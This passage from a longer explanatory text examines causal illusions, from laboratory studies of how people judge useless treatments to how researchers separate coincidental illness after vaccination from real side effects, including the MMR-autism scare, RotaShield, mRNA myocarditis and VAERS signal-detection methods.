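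Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, measured both effects in 85 people. The average rating was 43.7 when 80 per cent of patients recovered and 18.6 when 20 per cent did. Treating 80 per cent of patients instead of 20 raised the average from 31.3 to 43.5. The effect of treatment frequency was less reliable, as it was clear in people's first session but not in their second.

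In another experiment, 96 people saw each patient's outcome before the treatment in one session and after it in the other. The order hardly changed their ratings. In the virus experiment, people relied on the order in which events appeared on the screen, but here they already knew from the story which event was the treatment.

People who can choose when to act tend to act often, which gives them more coincidences to observe. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* (Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2022) reports an experiment in which students tested a switch that had no effect on a light bulb. The bulb lit up three times in four whether or not they pressed the switch. On average, the students pressed it in 60 per cent of trials and rated its control over the bulb at 50.4. Those who pressed it more often gave higher ratings.

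Matute and colleagues describe a loop in which people use a remedy more because it seems to work, which makes it seem to work even better. In one of their experiments, participants gave a useless drug less often if it always had side effects, and they were less convinced that it worked. More people may therefore believe in a useless remedy if it is harmless than if it is unpleasant. Participants don't have to be personally involved, since people who only watched someone else's sequence of treatments and recoveries gave ratings similar to those of the person who had chosen the treatments.

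Frequent treatment also leaves too few untreated patients for a good comparison, and treating everybody leaves none. With a recovery rate of 75 per cent, the difference in recovery rates between 50 treated and 50 untreated patients has a standard error of 9 percentage points. With 95 treated and 5 untreated, the standard error is 20 points.

Matute and colleagues found a similar but temporary bias in the Rescorla–Wagner model, a simple learning rule that divides credit for an outcome between the candidate cause and the background (everything else that is present). After each patient, the rule calculates

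error = outcome − total credit of everything present,

where the outcome is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. It then adds a fixed share of the error to the credit of each thing present. In their simulation the share was 0.24 for the drug and 0.08 for the background. If the first two patients take the drug and recover, the drug ends up with a credit of 0.40 and the background with 0.13. Untreated recoveries then raise the credit of the background alone. Over many patients the background comes to account for the recoveries, and the drug's credit falls towards zero. It falls most slowly when treatment and recovery are both common.

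### Whether the ratings are mistaken

Part of the effect comes from the rating scale. When the correct answer is 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, someone who is unsure can only err upwards. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed 119 people a light that had no connection with a series of electric shocks. The average rating was 56.8 on the usual scale, but 39.3 on a scale that also allowed people to say that the light prevented shocks. The usual scale therefore exaggerates the illusion but doesn't account for all of it.

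A participant may also have reasonable expectations that the experimenter does not share. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, give the example of a new drug after which three patients in ten recover. Readers compare this with the base rate of recovery they remember for the disease, so the drug seems useless if the patients have flu, which nearly everyone gets over, but impressive if they have cancer.

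The assumed base rate can reverse the conclusion. In the table, 60 of the 80 treated patients recovered. If a doctor knows that 75 per cent would have recovered without the drug, then even without data on untreated patients, these results favour "the drug is useless" over "the drug raises recovery to 90 per cent" by about 1,600 to 1. But if the doctor wrongly believes that only 25 per cent would have recovered without it, the same results favour "the drug raises recovery to 75 per cent" over "the drug is useless" by more than a billion billion to one.

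Blanco and Matute tested the influence of expectations with a story about alien eggs, for which nobody had a base rate in mind. Participants judged whether a chemical made the eggs produce mutants. It had no effect, and 70 per cent of eggs produced mutants with or without it. People who had first seen 20 untreated eggs with the same mutation rate gave the chemical an average rating of 33.1, compared with 50.6 for people who had not. In a second experiment the mutation rate was 30 per cent, and seeing untreated eggs first raised the average rating from 23.9 to 32.2.

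Both changes fit a rational analysis by Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen, in which a joint occurrence is stronger evidence of a link when the events are rare. Suppose that a treatment and a recovery each occur in one case in ten. If they are unrelated, they occur together in 1 per cent of cases. If they have a correlation of 0.5, they occur together in 5.5 per cent, so one joint occurrence favours a link by 5.5 to 1. If each occurs in nine cases in ten, the figures are 81 and 85.5 per cent, and a joint occurrence favours a link by only 1.06 to 1.

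This analysis explains why the ratings moved up or down, but it does not justify their size. People who had just learned the base rate still gave a useless chemical 33 points out of 100. The untrained group's ratings in the first experiment are even harder to justify. After rating the chemical as moderately effective, they estimated that 100 eggs would produce 52 mutants with it and 60 without it. They seem to have had roughly the right frequencies but not to have based their ratings on the difference.

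Another defence, from Peter Lovibond and colleagues, is that participants may not assume that treated and untreated patients are alike. If doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, and only 40 per cent of them would have recovered without it, a recovery rate of 75 per cent in both groups would mean that the drug worked very well.

The argument is sound, but it does not seem to explain the ratings. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions*, Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) told half of their participants that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and showed them the coin before each patient. These participants gave an average rating of 54.5, compared with 52.5 for those who heard nothing about a coin. In a second experiment, they explained why random assignment makes the groups comparable and admitted only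 people who correctly answered a question about it. The average ratings were 50.5 with the explanation and 48.0 without. In each experiment, half or more of the participants attributed the treated patients' recovery to both the drug and whatever had cured the untreated patients.

People may also be able to tell when they have caused something, yet take credit too readily. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, adapted Killeen's pigeon experiment for 371 students, who clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. In half of the trials the event depended on a click, and in the other half it happened regardless. The students had to say whether their click had caused the event, and immediately learned whether they were right.

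By the second half of the session the students were right about 80 per cent of the time, but they leaned towards "I did it", especially after gaining points. For example, someone who recognises 90 per cent of the events they caused and 70 per cent of those they did not is right 80 per cent of the time but still says "I did it" too often. The bias did not help the students, since they lost 10 points for either kind of wrong answer. It was also not a sign that they were bad at telling the two kinds of event apart, because the more accurate students were more biased.

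Gomes-Ng and colleagues conclude that some causal illusions may reflect a bias rather than an inability to detect the absence of a cause. That is plausible for clicks, but the students could use the timing of each event and received feedback on every answer, whereas a person whose cold clears up after drinking herbal tea gets no such feedback.

### Paying people and teaching them

If people rate a useless drug highly out of carelessness, paying them to be accurate should lower their ratings. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) tested this in *Reducing the causal illusion*. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the accurate rating was zero. The researchers offered participants a bonus of £2, minus 2 pence for every point by which the rating exceeded zero, which could triple a participant's pay. The bonus did not noticeably lower ratings, whether participants heard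 about it before they saw any patients or just before they gave the rating.

In another experiment, the researchers asked some participants to heal as many patients as possible and others to find out whether the drug worked. They explained that the second group should compare recovery with and without the drug. This group treated fewer patients and rated the useless drug lower. The improvement was clear only among people with a plentiful supply of the drug, who tended to treat almost everyone when their goal was healing. Because the two groups had different goals, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanation.

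A workshop for adolescents had a larger effect. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) first persuaded the pupils that an ordinary piece of ferrite improved their physical and mental abilities, then taught them why they needed a proper comparison. Half of the 60 pupils did the drug task before the workshop and half after it.

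| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated with the useless drug | 75% | 56% |
| Rating of the useless drug | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Rating of an effective drug | 70.3 | 71.8 |

The last row shows that the pupils had not simply become suspicious of all drugs. However, *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs in undergraduates* points out that the test closely resembled the lesson, so it is uncertain whether the pupils would apply the lesson in other situations.

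General medical training does not reliably prevent the error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute report that practising physicians also failed to realise that a fictitious drug was useless. An AI system had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to the drug, which may have led the physicians to expect an effect.

Giving people a specific rival explanation may help. Barreiro and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people offered less money for a multivitamin after seeing how people fared with and without it and reading that modern diets already supply enough vitamins. Assigning treatment by coin toss rules out many other explanations for a difference between groups, but it does not explain why untreated patients get better.

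### Regression to the mean

In the laboratory task, a patient's chance of recovery does not depend on when treatment begins. Real patients usually seek treatment when they feel unusually bad, so some further improvement would follow even without treatment. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one.

Long-lasting back pain, for example, varies from week to week around a level that differs from person to person. A very high pain score usually reflects both a high usual level and a bad week. The usual level is still there at the next measurement, but the week will probably be more ordinary. If the average and the spread of the scores stay the same and the two measurements have a linear relationship, then

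expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean),

where r is the correlation between the first and second scores.

Suppose that pain scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the correlation r between a patient's first and second scores is 0.5. A patient who first scores 70 is two standard deviations above average. Without any treatment, the expected second score is 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55, which is one standard deviation above average. The patient really is in less pain, and even a treatment that made the pain 5 points worse would, on average, be followed by an improvement of 10 points.

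Scores seem to fall because someone selected patients with high first scores, not because time passed. The formula also works backwards, so patients who score 70 at the second measurement averaged 55 at the first. Other people's scores rise, and the population as a whole is in as much pain as before.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered this effect while teaching flight instructors in the Israeli air force. He had told them that praise works better than punishment for teaching a skill, and an experienced instructor objected. In the version Kahneman published with Amos Tversky in 1974, the instructors had noticed that pupils usually landed worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one.

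The instructors had observed the sequence correctly. But suppose that landings have an average mark of 50 and that the correlation between one landing and the next is 0.3. The landing after one marked 70 will average 56, and the landing after one marked 30 will average 44, even if the instructor says nothing. Since instructors praise good landings and criticise bad ones, praise will seem to make the next landing worse and criticism will seem to make it better.

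Kahneman demonstrated this by having each instructor throw two coins at a target behind his back, with no feedback on the first throw. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved. This does not prove that praise works. To test that, the instructors could have praised a random selection of the very good landings and said nothing after the rest.

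### What a control group adds

A control group shows how much improvement would have come anyway. Suppose all the patients in a trial have a pain score of 70, and a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. If the average score falls to 55 in the untreated patients and 50 in the treated patients, 15 of the treated patients' 20 points of improvement would have happened without treatment. Only the remaining 5 are evidence that the treatment works. If the untreated patients take an identical-looking dummy pill, the difference cannot be due to the expectation of getting better.

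The control group must start in the same condition as the treated group. People with an average pain score of 40 would on average stay at 40, so comparing the patients with them would make the treatment seem responsible for the patients' whole 20-point improvement.

The groups must also be large enough. In this example, the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points with 10 patients in each group, so chance differences could easily hide a real benefit of 5 points. With 100 in each group, the standard error is 1.8 points.

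Testing the same people with and without a treatment can give misleading results if the treatment always comes second. Barberia and colleagues did this deliberately in their workshop. The pupils did each physical exercise first without the piece of ferrite and then while holding it, so any improvement could have come from warming up and practice. Having half of the pupils hold the ferrite on the first attempt would have separated its effect from that of practice.

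### Stopping a treatment and starting it again

One patient can provide better evidence by stopping a treatment and later restarting it. Suppose that a patient has a rash that comes and goes. When it is bad, it fades by itself within a week with probability 0.3, and when it has faded, it returns within a week with probability 0.2. Suppose also that if a cream works, each expected change (fading with the cream, returning without it) happens with probability 0.8. If the weeks are independent, the evidence builds up as follows:

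| What the patient has seen so far | Probability if the cream is useless | Probability if it works | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the cream, rash faded | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Then stopped, rash returned | 0.06 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Then restarted, rash faded again | 0.018 | 0.512 | 28 |

The first recovery alone is weak evidence that the cream works, because rashes often fade without treatment. The rash's return suggests that it had not healed for good, and if the cream were useless, the second recovery would be another coincidence.

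This calculation assumes that the patient does not decide when to switch by how the rash looks. If someone starts the cream in the worst weeks and stops in the best ones, the rash will often change as expected because of regression to the mean. If each change had a probability of 0.7 even with a useless cream, the complete sequence would favour the cream by only 1.5 to 1. The patient can avoid this problem by fixing the dates in advance, preferably at random. If someone else supplies an identical cream without the active ingredient for the "off" weeks, the patient's expectations will also be the same in the "on" and "off" weeks.

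Doctors can test a treatment by stopping and restarting it only if the condition lasts and the treatment's effect wears off. An infection that stays away after a course of antibiotics doesn't show that the antibiotics were useless. Doctors also use this method to investigate suspected side effects, and call the second exposure a rechallenge. A reaction that stops when the patient stops taking a drug and returns with the next dose is much better evidence that the drug is responsible than a single reaction. But if the reaction was severe, repeating it on purpose may be too dangerous.

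## Illness after vaccination: coincidence, false alarms and real signals

People who take a medicine are usually ill already and many then get better, whereas people who get a vaccine are usually healthy and some later fall ill. The vaccine comes before these illnesses whether or not it caused them. Reasoning from this order helped start a false alarm about autism that has lasted since 1998. But similar sequences also alerted doctors to two real side effects, a bowel obstruction in infants and heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

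### How many coincidences to expect

Researchers can estimate how many people would have fallen ill soon after a vaccination even if the vaccine were water:

expected coincidences = people vaccinated × background rate × length of the window.

Background rate is the epidemiologists' name for the base rate. Steven Black and colleagues published such estimates in *The Lancet* in 2009, when many countries were about to vaccinate against pandemic H1N1 influenza. One of the illnesses was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. At a British rate of about 1.87 cases per 100,000 people a year, 10 million vaccinated people would have

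10,000,000 × 1.87/100,000 × 42/365 = 21.5 cases

within six weeks. Black and colleagues also calculated that of every million pregnant women who got the vaccine, 397 would miscarry within a day by coincidence.

A patient who develops Guillain-Barré syndrome two weeks after a vaccination has good reason to be struck by the timing, because the probability that a given person develops it in a given six weeks is only about 2 in a million. But when millions of people are vaccinated, someone is almost certain to develop it soon afterwards by chance. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* reports that 82 million people in China had received an H1N1 vaccine by the end of February 2010. At the British background rate, about 177 of them would have developed the syndrome within six weeks of the injection.

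The estimate is most useful if researchers make it before the reports arrive. *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario* (Deeks, Lim and colleagues, 2011) gives both the number of cases to expect by coincidence and the number a vaccine would add if it caused the syndrome. An influenza vaccine used in the United States in 1976 had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people. If a new vaccine did the same, 10 million vaccinated people would have about 121 cases instead of 21.5, which chance could not explain. Among 100,000 people, it would add one case to an expected 0.2. A single case would be hard to interpret, since chance alone produces at least one in 19 per cent of groups that size.

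These comparisons depend on using the right background rate. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* gives the example of Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is four times as common in adults over 65 as in children. If older people get a vaccine first, comparing them with the average rate for the whole population will make the vaccine look dangerous. In the paper's tests, simple comparisons with past rates missed fewer than 10 per cent of real effects, but in some scenarios they raised a false alarm every time. The false alarm rate fell to about 50 per cent when the researchers adjusted for age and sex and measured the background rate from the date of a healthcare visit. Measuring from a visit helps because people who have just seen a doctor are more likely to get a diagnosis of any kind.

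### Autism and the MMR vaccine

Children usually get their first dose of MMR, the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, soon after their first birthday. Parents of autistic children often notice the first signs in the following year, when other children are learning to talk. Some autistic children lose words they had learned. Many parents therefore see a healthy child get a vaccine and then begin to change.

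Suppose that 600,000 children a year get the vaccine at 13 months, that 1 per cent of them are autistic, and that their first signs appear evenly over the second year of life. Even if the vaccine has no effect, about 230 children a year will show their first signs within two weeks after vaccination. Another 230 will show them in the two weeks before, but nobody will connect those signs with the vaccine.

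In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described in *The Lancet* 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders. For eight of them, parents or a doctor had linked the start of the disorder to the MMR vaccine, and the first behavioural signs had appeared an average of 6.3 days after the injection. Eight such children would not have been hard to find among 230 a year, and campaigners against the vaccine had helped to recruit some of the families. The paper had no comparison group, so nobody could tell from it whether autism was more common in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated ones. The researchers wrote that they had not proved an association.

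The paper even got the order of events wrong for some of the children. The journalist Brian Deer compared it with the children's medical records and reported in 2011 that five of the 12 had shown developmental problems before they got the vaccine. By then most of Wakefield's co-authors had withdrawn the suggestion of a link. *The Lancet* had retracted the whole paper in 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council found that the paper misdescribed how the children were chosen and whether an ethics committee had approved the research.

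A better test compares vaccinated children with unvaccinated children of the same age, because both groups pass through the age at which the signs appear. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues did this with Denmark's national registers in a 2002 study of 537,303 children. The risk of autism in vaccinated children was 0.92 times that in unvaccinated children, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.68 to 1.24. In a 2019 study, Anders Hviid and colleagues used the registers to follow 657,461 children born later, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of new diagnoses at the same age, was 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02). They found no cluster of diagnoses in the period after vaccination and no increase among vaccinated children who had an autistic sibling.

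The Danish parents chose whether to vaccinate, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Parents who had noticed something unusual about their child may have put off the vaccine, which would have made vaccinated children look less likely to be autistic. Hviid and colleagues adjusted for several risk factors, including autism in siblings, but could not adjust for everything a parent might notice. Still, this bias could hide a large effect of the vaccine only if the bias were about as large.

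### What the CDC's page argues

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. It rewrote the page in November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and called the statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

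The CDC based its argument partly on gaps in the research. Most of the large studies concern MMR, and in 2012 the US Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC also pointed out that autism diagnoses had risen along with the number of vaccines given to infants, and cited a study that found a correlation between autism and aluminium, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. It acknowledged that correlation does not prove causation.

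Researchers replied that no study can show that a risk is exactly zero, only set an upper limit on it, so "not ruled out" applies to everything a child is exposed to in the first two years. About 1 per cent of the children in Hviid's study received an autism diagnosis, and the upper end of the confidence interval allows for a relative increase of 2 per cent in that rate. If the comparison was fair, MMR could account for at most about 2 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. An effect confined to a very small number of children could still go unnoticed, but it could not explain much of the rise in diagnoses.

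The gap for other vaccines has also narrowed since 2012. In 2025 Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues compared 1.2 million Danish children who had received different amounts of aluminium from vaccines by the age of two. The rate of neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism, was 7% lower for each additional milligram (interval 3% to 10% lower). Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, partly because it lacked a proper unvaccinated group, and the journal refused. The objection has some force, because very few of the children had received no aluminium. But if aluminium caused autism, children who received more of it should still have had higher rates of autism. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies of vaccines and autism in December 2025 and again found no causal link.

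### Intussusception after the first rotavirus vaccine

In 1998, American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, in doses at about two, four and six months. In the trials before its approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trials were too small to rule out a rare side effect. If a vaccine injures one infant in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including no such injury.

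By July 1999 the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects American reports of illness after vaccination, had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The CDC estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses and that the background rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, about 15 cases would have occurred within a week of a dose by coincidence, which is more than the 12 reported.

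Doctors do not report every illness to VAERS, so 12 reports could mean many more cases, but the pattern of the reports was more worrying than their number. Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose, although intussusception is less common at two months than a few months later. The cases also clustered in the first week after a dose, whereas coincidental cases should have been spread over several weeks. In July, the CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine while it investigated.

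This was a reasonable precaution, but the clustering could have come from how doctors report cases. A doctor who sees a sick infant three days after a vaccination is more likely to suspect the vaccine than one who sees the same illness two months later. To avoid this problem, Trudy Murphy and colleagues looked for cases in hospital records, whether or not anyone had suspected the vaccine. They compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. The odds of having received a first dose 3 to 14 days earlier were about 22 times as high among the sick infants. The team estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer had withdrawn RotaShield in October 1999, about 16 months before Murphy's team published these results.

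### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

In 2021, reports emerged of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines against COVID-19, which use messenger RNA (mRNA). The excess over the background rate was obvious. Matthew Oster and colleagues reviewed American reports to VAERS and found 105.9 cases within seven days per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine in males aged 16 and 17. Even at a high background rate of 10 cases per 100,000 people a year, a million people would have only 1.9 cases in a week.

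The cases also had a consistent pattern, which researchers found in several countries. Most patients were young and male, most had just had a second dose, and symptoms typically began about two days later. Taipei Times (2024) reported on a study of 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries, which covered 13 conditions and repeatedly found more myocarditis than expected after mRNA vaccines. The excess was largest after the second Moderna dose, at about six times the expected number of cases.

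This ratio is far smaller than the one for teenage boys because the study included all ages and counted cases over six weeks. Suppose a vaccine causes 50 extra cases per million in the first week and none later, and the background rate is 2 per million a week. A researcher who counts only the first week will find 52 cases per million where 2 would be expected, a ratio of 26. Over six weeks there will be 62 cases against an expected 12, a ratio of about 5. Including people who are not at risk lowers the ratio further. A window that is too short misses real cases, and choosing the window after looking at the cases can make a chance cluster look impressive.

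### Temporality among Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient (more of the cause brings more of the effect), plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. Temporality is the requirement that the cause come before the effect. Hill thought this could be hard to establish for diseases that develop slowly, since a diet may lead to a disease or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat.

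Hill did not treat any of his nine considerations for judging causation as essential. Later epidemiologists, including Kenneth Rothman, have made an exception for temporality, the condition that a cause must come before its effect, because a causal claim can be true without meeting any of the others. An effect can be real even if it is weak or nobody has explained it yet. But if a child's developmental problems began before the vaccination, the vaccination did not start them.

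Temporality is also the easiest of the nine to satisfy. Anyone who falls ill after a vaccination meets it, including the 21.5 Guillain-Barré patients expected by coincidence. The case against RotaShield and the mRNA vaccines also had strength, because the excess was large, consistency, because the excess appeared across different groups of patients, and specificity, because it involved particular illnesses and was greatest after a particular dose.

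### Comparing people with themselves

Vaccinated and unvaccinated people may differ in ways that no register records. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995, avoids comparing the two groups. Researchers take only people who had the illness. They choose a risk window after vaccination and compare it with the rest of the time for which they observed the same people:

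rate ratio = (cases in the window / days in the window) ÷ (cases at other times / days at other times).

Suppose that 60 people each had a certain illness once during the year they got a vaccine. Twelve fell ill in the 14-day risk window and 48 in the other 351 days.

rate ratio = (12/14) ÷ (48/351) = 6.3.

About 2 people would have fallen ill in the window at the rate seen on the other days, so the vaccine would account for about 10 of the 12 cases there. If the vaccine had no effect, 12 or more of the 60 cases would fall in the window by chance less than one time in 100,000.

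A little algebra explains why people's lasting characteristics do not matter. Let λ be a person's usual probability of falling ill on any one day, and suppose that the vaccine multiplies it by ρ during the window. If the window has r days and there are c other days, then for someone who fell ill once,

P(fell ill in the window) = λρr / (λρr + λc) = ρr / (ρr + c).

Because λ cancels, factors that raise a person's risk equally all year do not make the illness more likely to fall in the window. This holds even if genes, long-term poverty or a chronic disease make one person ten times as likely as another to fall ill.

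Murphy and colleagues also used this method to study RotaShield. The rate of intussusception 3 to 14 days after the first dose was 29 times the rate at other times, which agrees fairly well with the result of their comparison between infants.

The method does not control for anything that changes during the year. Infants become more prone to intussusception in their first months, so researchers must compare days at similar ages. Seasons can also distort the comparison. Taiwan began its H1N1 vaccinations on 1 November 2009, at the peak of the pandemic, according to *Safety of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Taiwan*, a self-controlled case series. Influenza can lead to Guillain-Barré syndrome, so if many people caught it around the time of their vaccination, a simple self-comparison would make cases caused by the virus look like effects of the vaccine.

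The illness can also affect when people get the vaccine. Someone who has just been in hospital will probably postpone an injection, which leaves unusually few cases in the weeks before vaccination. Counting those weeks as ordinary time makes the risk after vaccination look higher than it is, so researchers often leave them out. If an illness kills people or deters them from later doses, the standard method needs further changes. The result is also only a ratio, so a rate 29 times as high may still mean very few cases if the illness is rare.

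This method requires a reliable date for the start of the illness, which autism rarely has. Brent Taylor and colleagues tried it on 498 autistic children in London in 1999. Children were no more likely to lose skills in the two months after MMR than at other times (rate ratio 0.92), although the confidence interval was wide (0.38 to 2.21). Slightly more parents than expected first became concerned within six months of the vaccination. Taylor and colleagues traced this excess to parents who gave their child's age at the time as "18 months", a round figure that falls within six months of a vaccination at 13 months.

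A vaccine can also change when an illness starts without changing who gets it. CIDRAP's *A gap is not a finding*, an opinion piece by the physician Jake Scott, describes 14 children who had severe seizures within 72 hours of a whooping cough vaccination and then developed lasting epilepsy. Doctors had concluded that the vaccine had injured the children's brains. In 2006 researchers found that 11 of the 14 had mutations in SCN1A, a gene that helps control electrical signals in the brain. Where they could check, the mutation had arisen before birth and neither parent had it.

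The same group later studied 40 children with SCN1A-related disease. Those whose first seizure came on the day of a vaccination or the day after began having seizures about eight weeks earlier, on average, than the others. Their later seizures and intellectual development were no worse. So the vaccination may have brought forward the first seizure, perhaps by causing a fever, but it does not seem to have caused the epilepsy. A self-controlled study that counted first seizures could find a high rate ratio just after vaccination, which readers could easily mistake for a measure of how many children were harmed.

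### What spontaneous reports can show

VAERS is a spontaneous reporting system, so it relies on people to send in reports. Vaccine manufacturers must report the cases they learn of, while reports from patients are voluntary. It can pick up a rare problem quickly, as it did with RotaShield. But *Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization* points out that VAERS does not record how many doses people received, so nobody can calculate the risk of an illness from the reports alone. People also report more when a vaccine is in the news. An earlier BMJ investigation found that the public version of the database contains only the initial reports, while officials keep later corrections in a separate system.

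Researchers can partly correct for the tendency to report illnesses that begin soon after vaccination. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* covers 21 years of VAERS reports and compares how soon Guillain-Barré syndrome began with how soon other reported illnesses did. If doctors were simply more likely to report any illness that began quickly, all of the illnesses should show a similar pattern. The comparison doesn't fully remove this bias, because doctors may be especially alert to the timing of an illness they already associate with vaccines.

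Because analysts don't know how many doses were given, they often look for illnesses that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one vaccine. A dispute about how to do this began in September 2026, when *The BMJ* published an investigation by the journalist David Willman. StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026) summarises its findings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned by early 2021 that its main method could miss side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines. Ana Szarfman, an FDA medical officer, offered a better method, but her superiors told her to stop sending her analyses. The CDC had planned to run a second method alongside the FDA's but did not start until 2022. For 13 weeks in a row that year, the CDC's method flagged heart inflammation, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears, while the FDA's flagged none of them.

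An invented set of 100,000 reports shows how two methods can disagree about the same data:

| Reports about | Myocarditis | All illnesses | Share with myocarditis |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | 900 | 90,000 | 1.00% |
| Other vaccines | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| All vaccines | 910 | 100,000 | 0.91% |

The CDC's method, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share for the vaccine in question by the share for other vaccines. The result here is 1.00/0.10, or 10, which looks alarming. The FDA's method, empirical Bayes, starts by dividing by the share for all vaccines together, which gives 1.00/0.91, or 1.1. This ratio looks unremarkable because the COVID-19 vaccines supplied most of the reports used for comparison.

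The vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, quoted in Tribe (2026), *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*, calls this problem masking and compares it to looking for a brake defect in red cars at a repair shop where nearly every car is red. If COVID-19 vaccines account for 90 per cent of all reports, the second ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11, even if every myocarditis report in the database concerns them. That is well below the threshold of 2.5 for a signal given in a British paper for the Commission on Human Medicines (2022), which examined the same problem. Analysing Pfizer and Moderna separately does not help much if both cause the same illness, because each makes the other look normal.

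The FDA's method then makes the ratio even more conservative. Fung (2026) explains in *When statistical models fail* that the method pulls each result towards the value expected if the vaccine had no effect, and summarises the remaining uncertainty with a type of average that gives less weight to large values. This sensibly guards against false alarms from a handful of reports, but during the pandemic it left a method that could hardly raise an alarm at all.

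Fung also criticises the CDC's method, which flagged almost everything. An analyst who tests 1,000 combinations of vaccine and illness at the usual 5 per cent level will get about 50 false alarms even if none of the vaccines causes any of the illnesses. The comparison group can also be unsuitable. Infants receive many of the other vaccines and cannot report ringing in the ears, so that symptom will make up a larger share of reports about any vaccine for adults.

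Some of Willman's critics did not defend the FDA's method. *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers* (vaxopedia.org, 2026) argues that studies have not linked some of the flagged conditions, such as Bell's palsy, to the vaccines. It also offers an innocent explanation for why Israel noticed myocarditis first. The illness mainly followed second doses, and Israel soon vaccinated people of all ages, whereas most young Americans had to wait until March or April 2021. *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative* (Gorski, 2026) objects to the story that the investigation supports. Politicians had already taken up that story. In April 2026, *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (Office of Senator Ron Johnson, 2026) announced a hearing on whether officials had "purposely turned a blind eye".

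The flaw in the FDA's method follows from the arithmetic, but how much harm it did is less clear. Petousis-Harris notes that other analyses, some of them of VAERS itself, identified myocarditis in 2021 anyway. The delay was partly because young Americans were vaccinated late. But if the vaccine caused 50 cases per million second doses in young men, 200,000 doses would have produced about 10 cases in a week, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. A simple comparison with the background rate could therefore have detected the excess early in the vaccination of young men, provided that doctors reported the cases promptly. For the other flagged conditions, a better method would have given officials a reason to investigate, but it would not have shown that the vaccines caused them.

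Reading reports one at a time doesn't remove the uncertainty either. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine regulator, wrote in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 of 96 children whose deaths had been reported to VAERS. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal* points out that the memo contained no clinical evidence. The newsletter Inside Medicine reported that the FDA's own scientists reviewed the deaths and put the number linked to the vaccines between zero and seven. The range is wide because an examiner can look for other causes of death but cannot see what would have happened to the child without the vaccine.

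A signal is most useful when researchers follow it up in data that include everyone who got the vaccine. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* describes this process for the shingles vaccine Shingrix. In a network of health records, the CDC noticed more Guillain-Barré syndrome after Shingrix than after an older shingles vaccine. Researchers from the FDA and other agencies then checked the records of Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. They compared each patient's first six weeks after vaccination with later weeks, and in 2021 reported a rate ratio of 2.8. That amounted to about 3 extra cases per million doses, a risk too small for any patient or doctor to recognise from the order of events alone.

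## Money and income: does the series that moves first cause the other?

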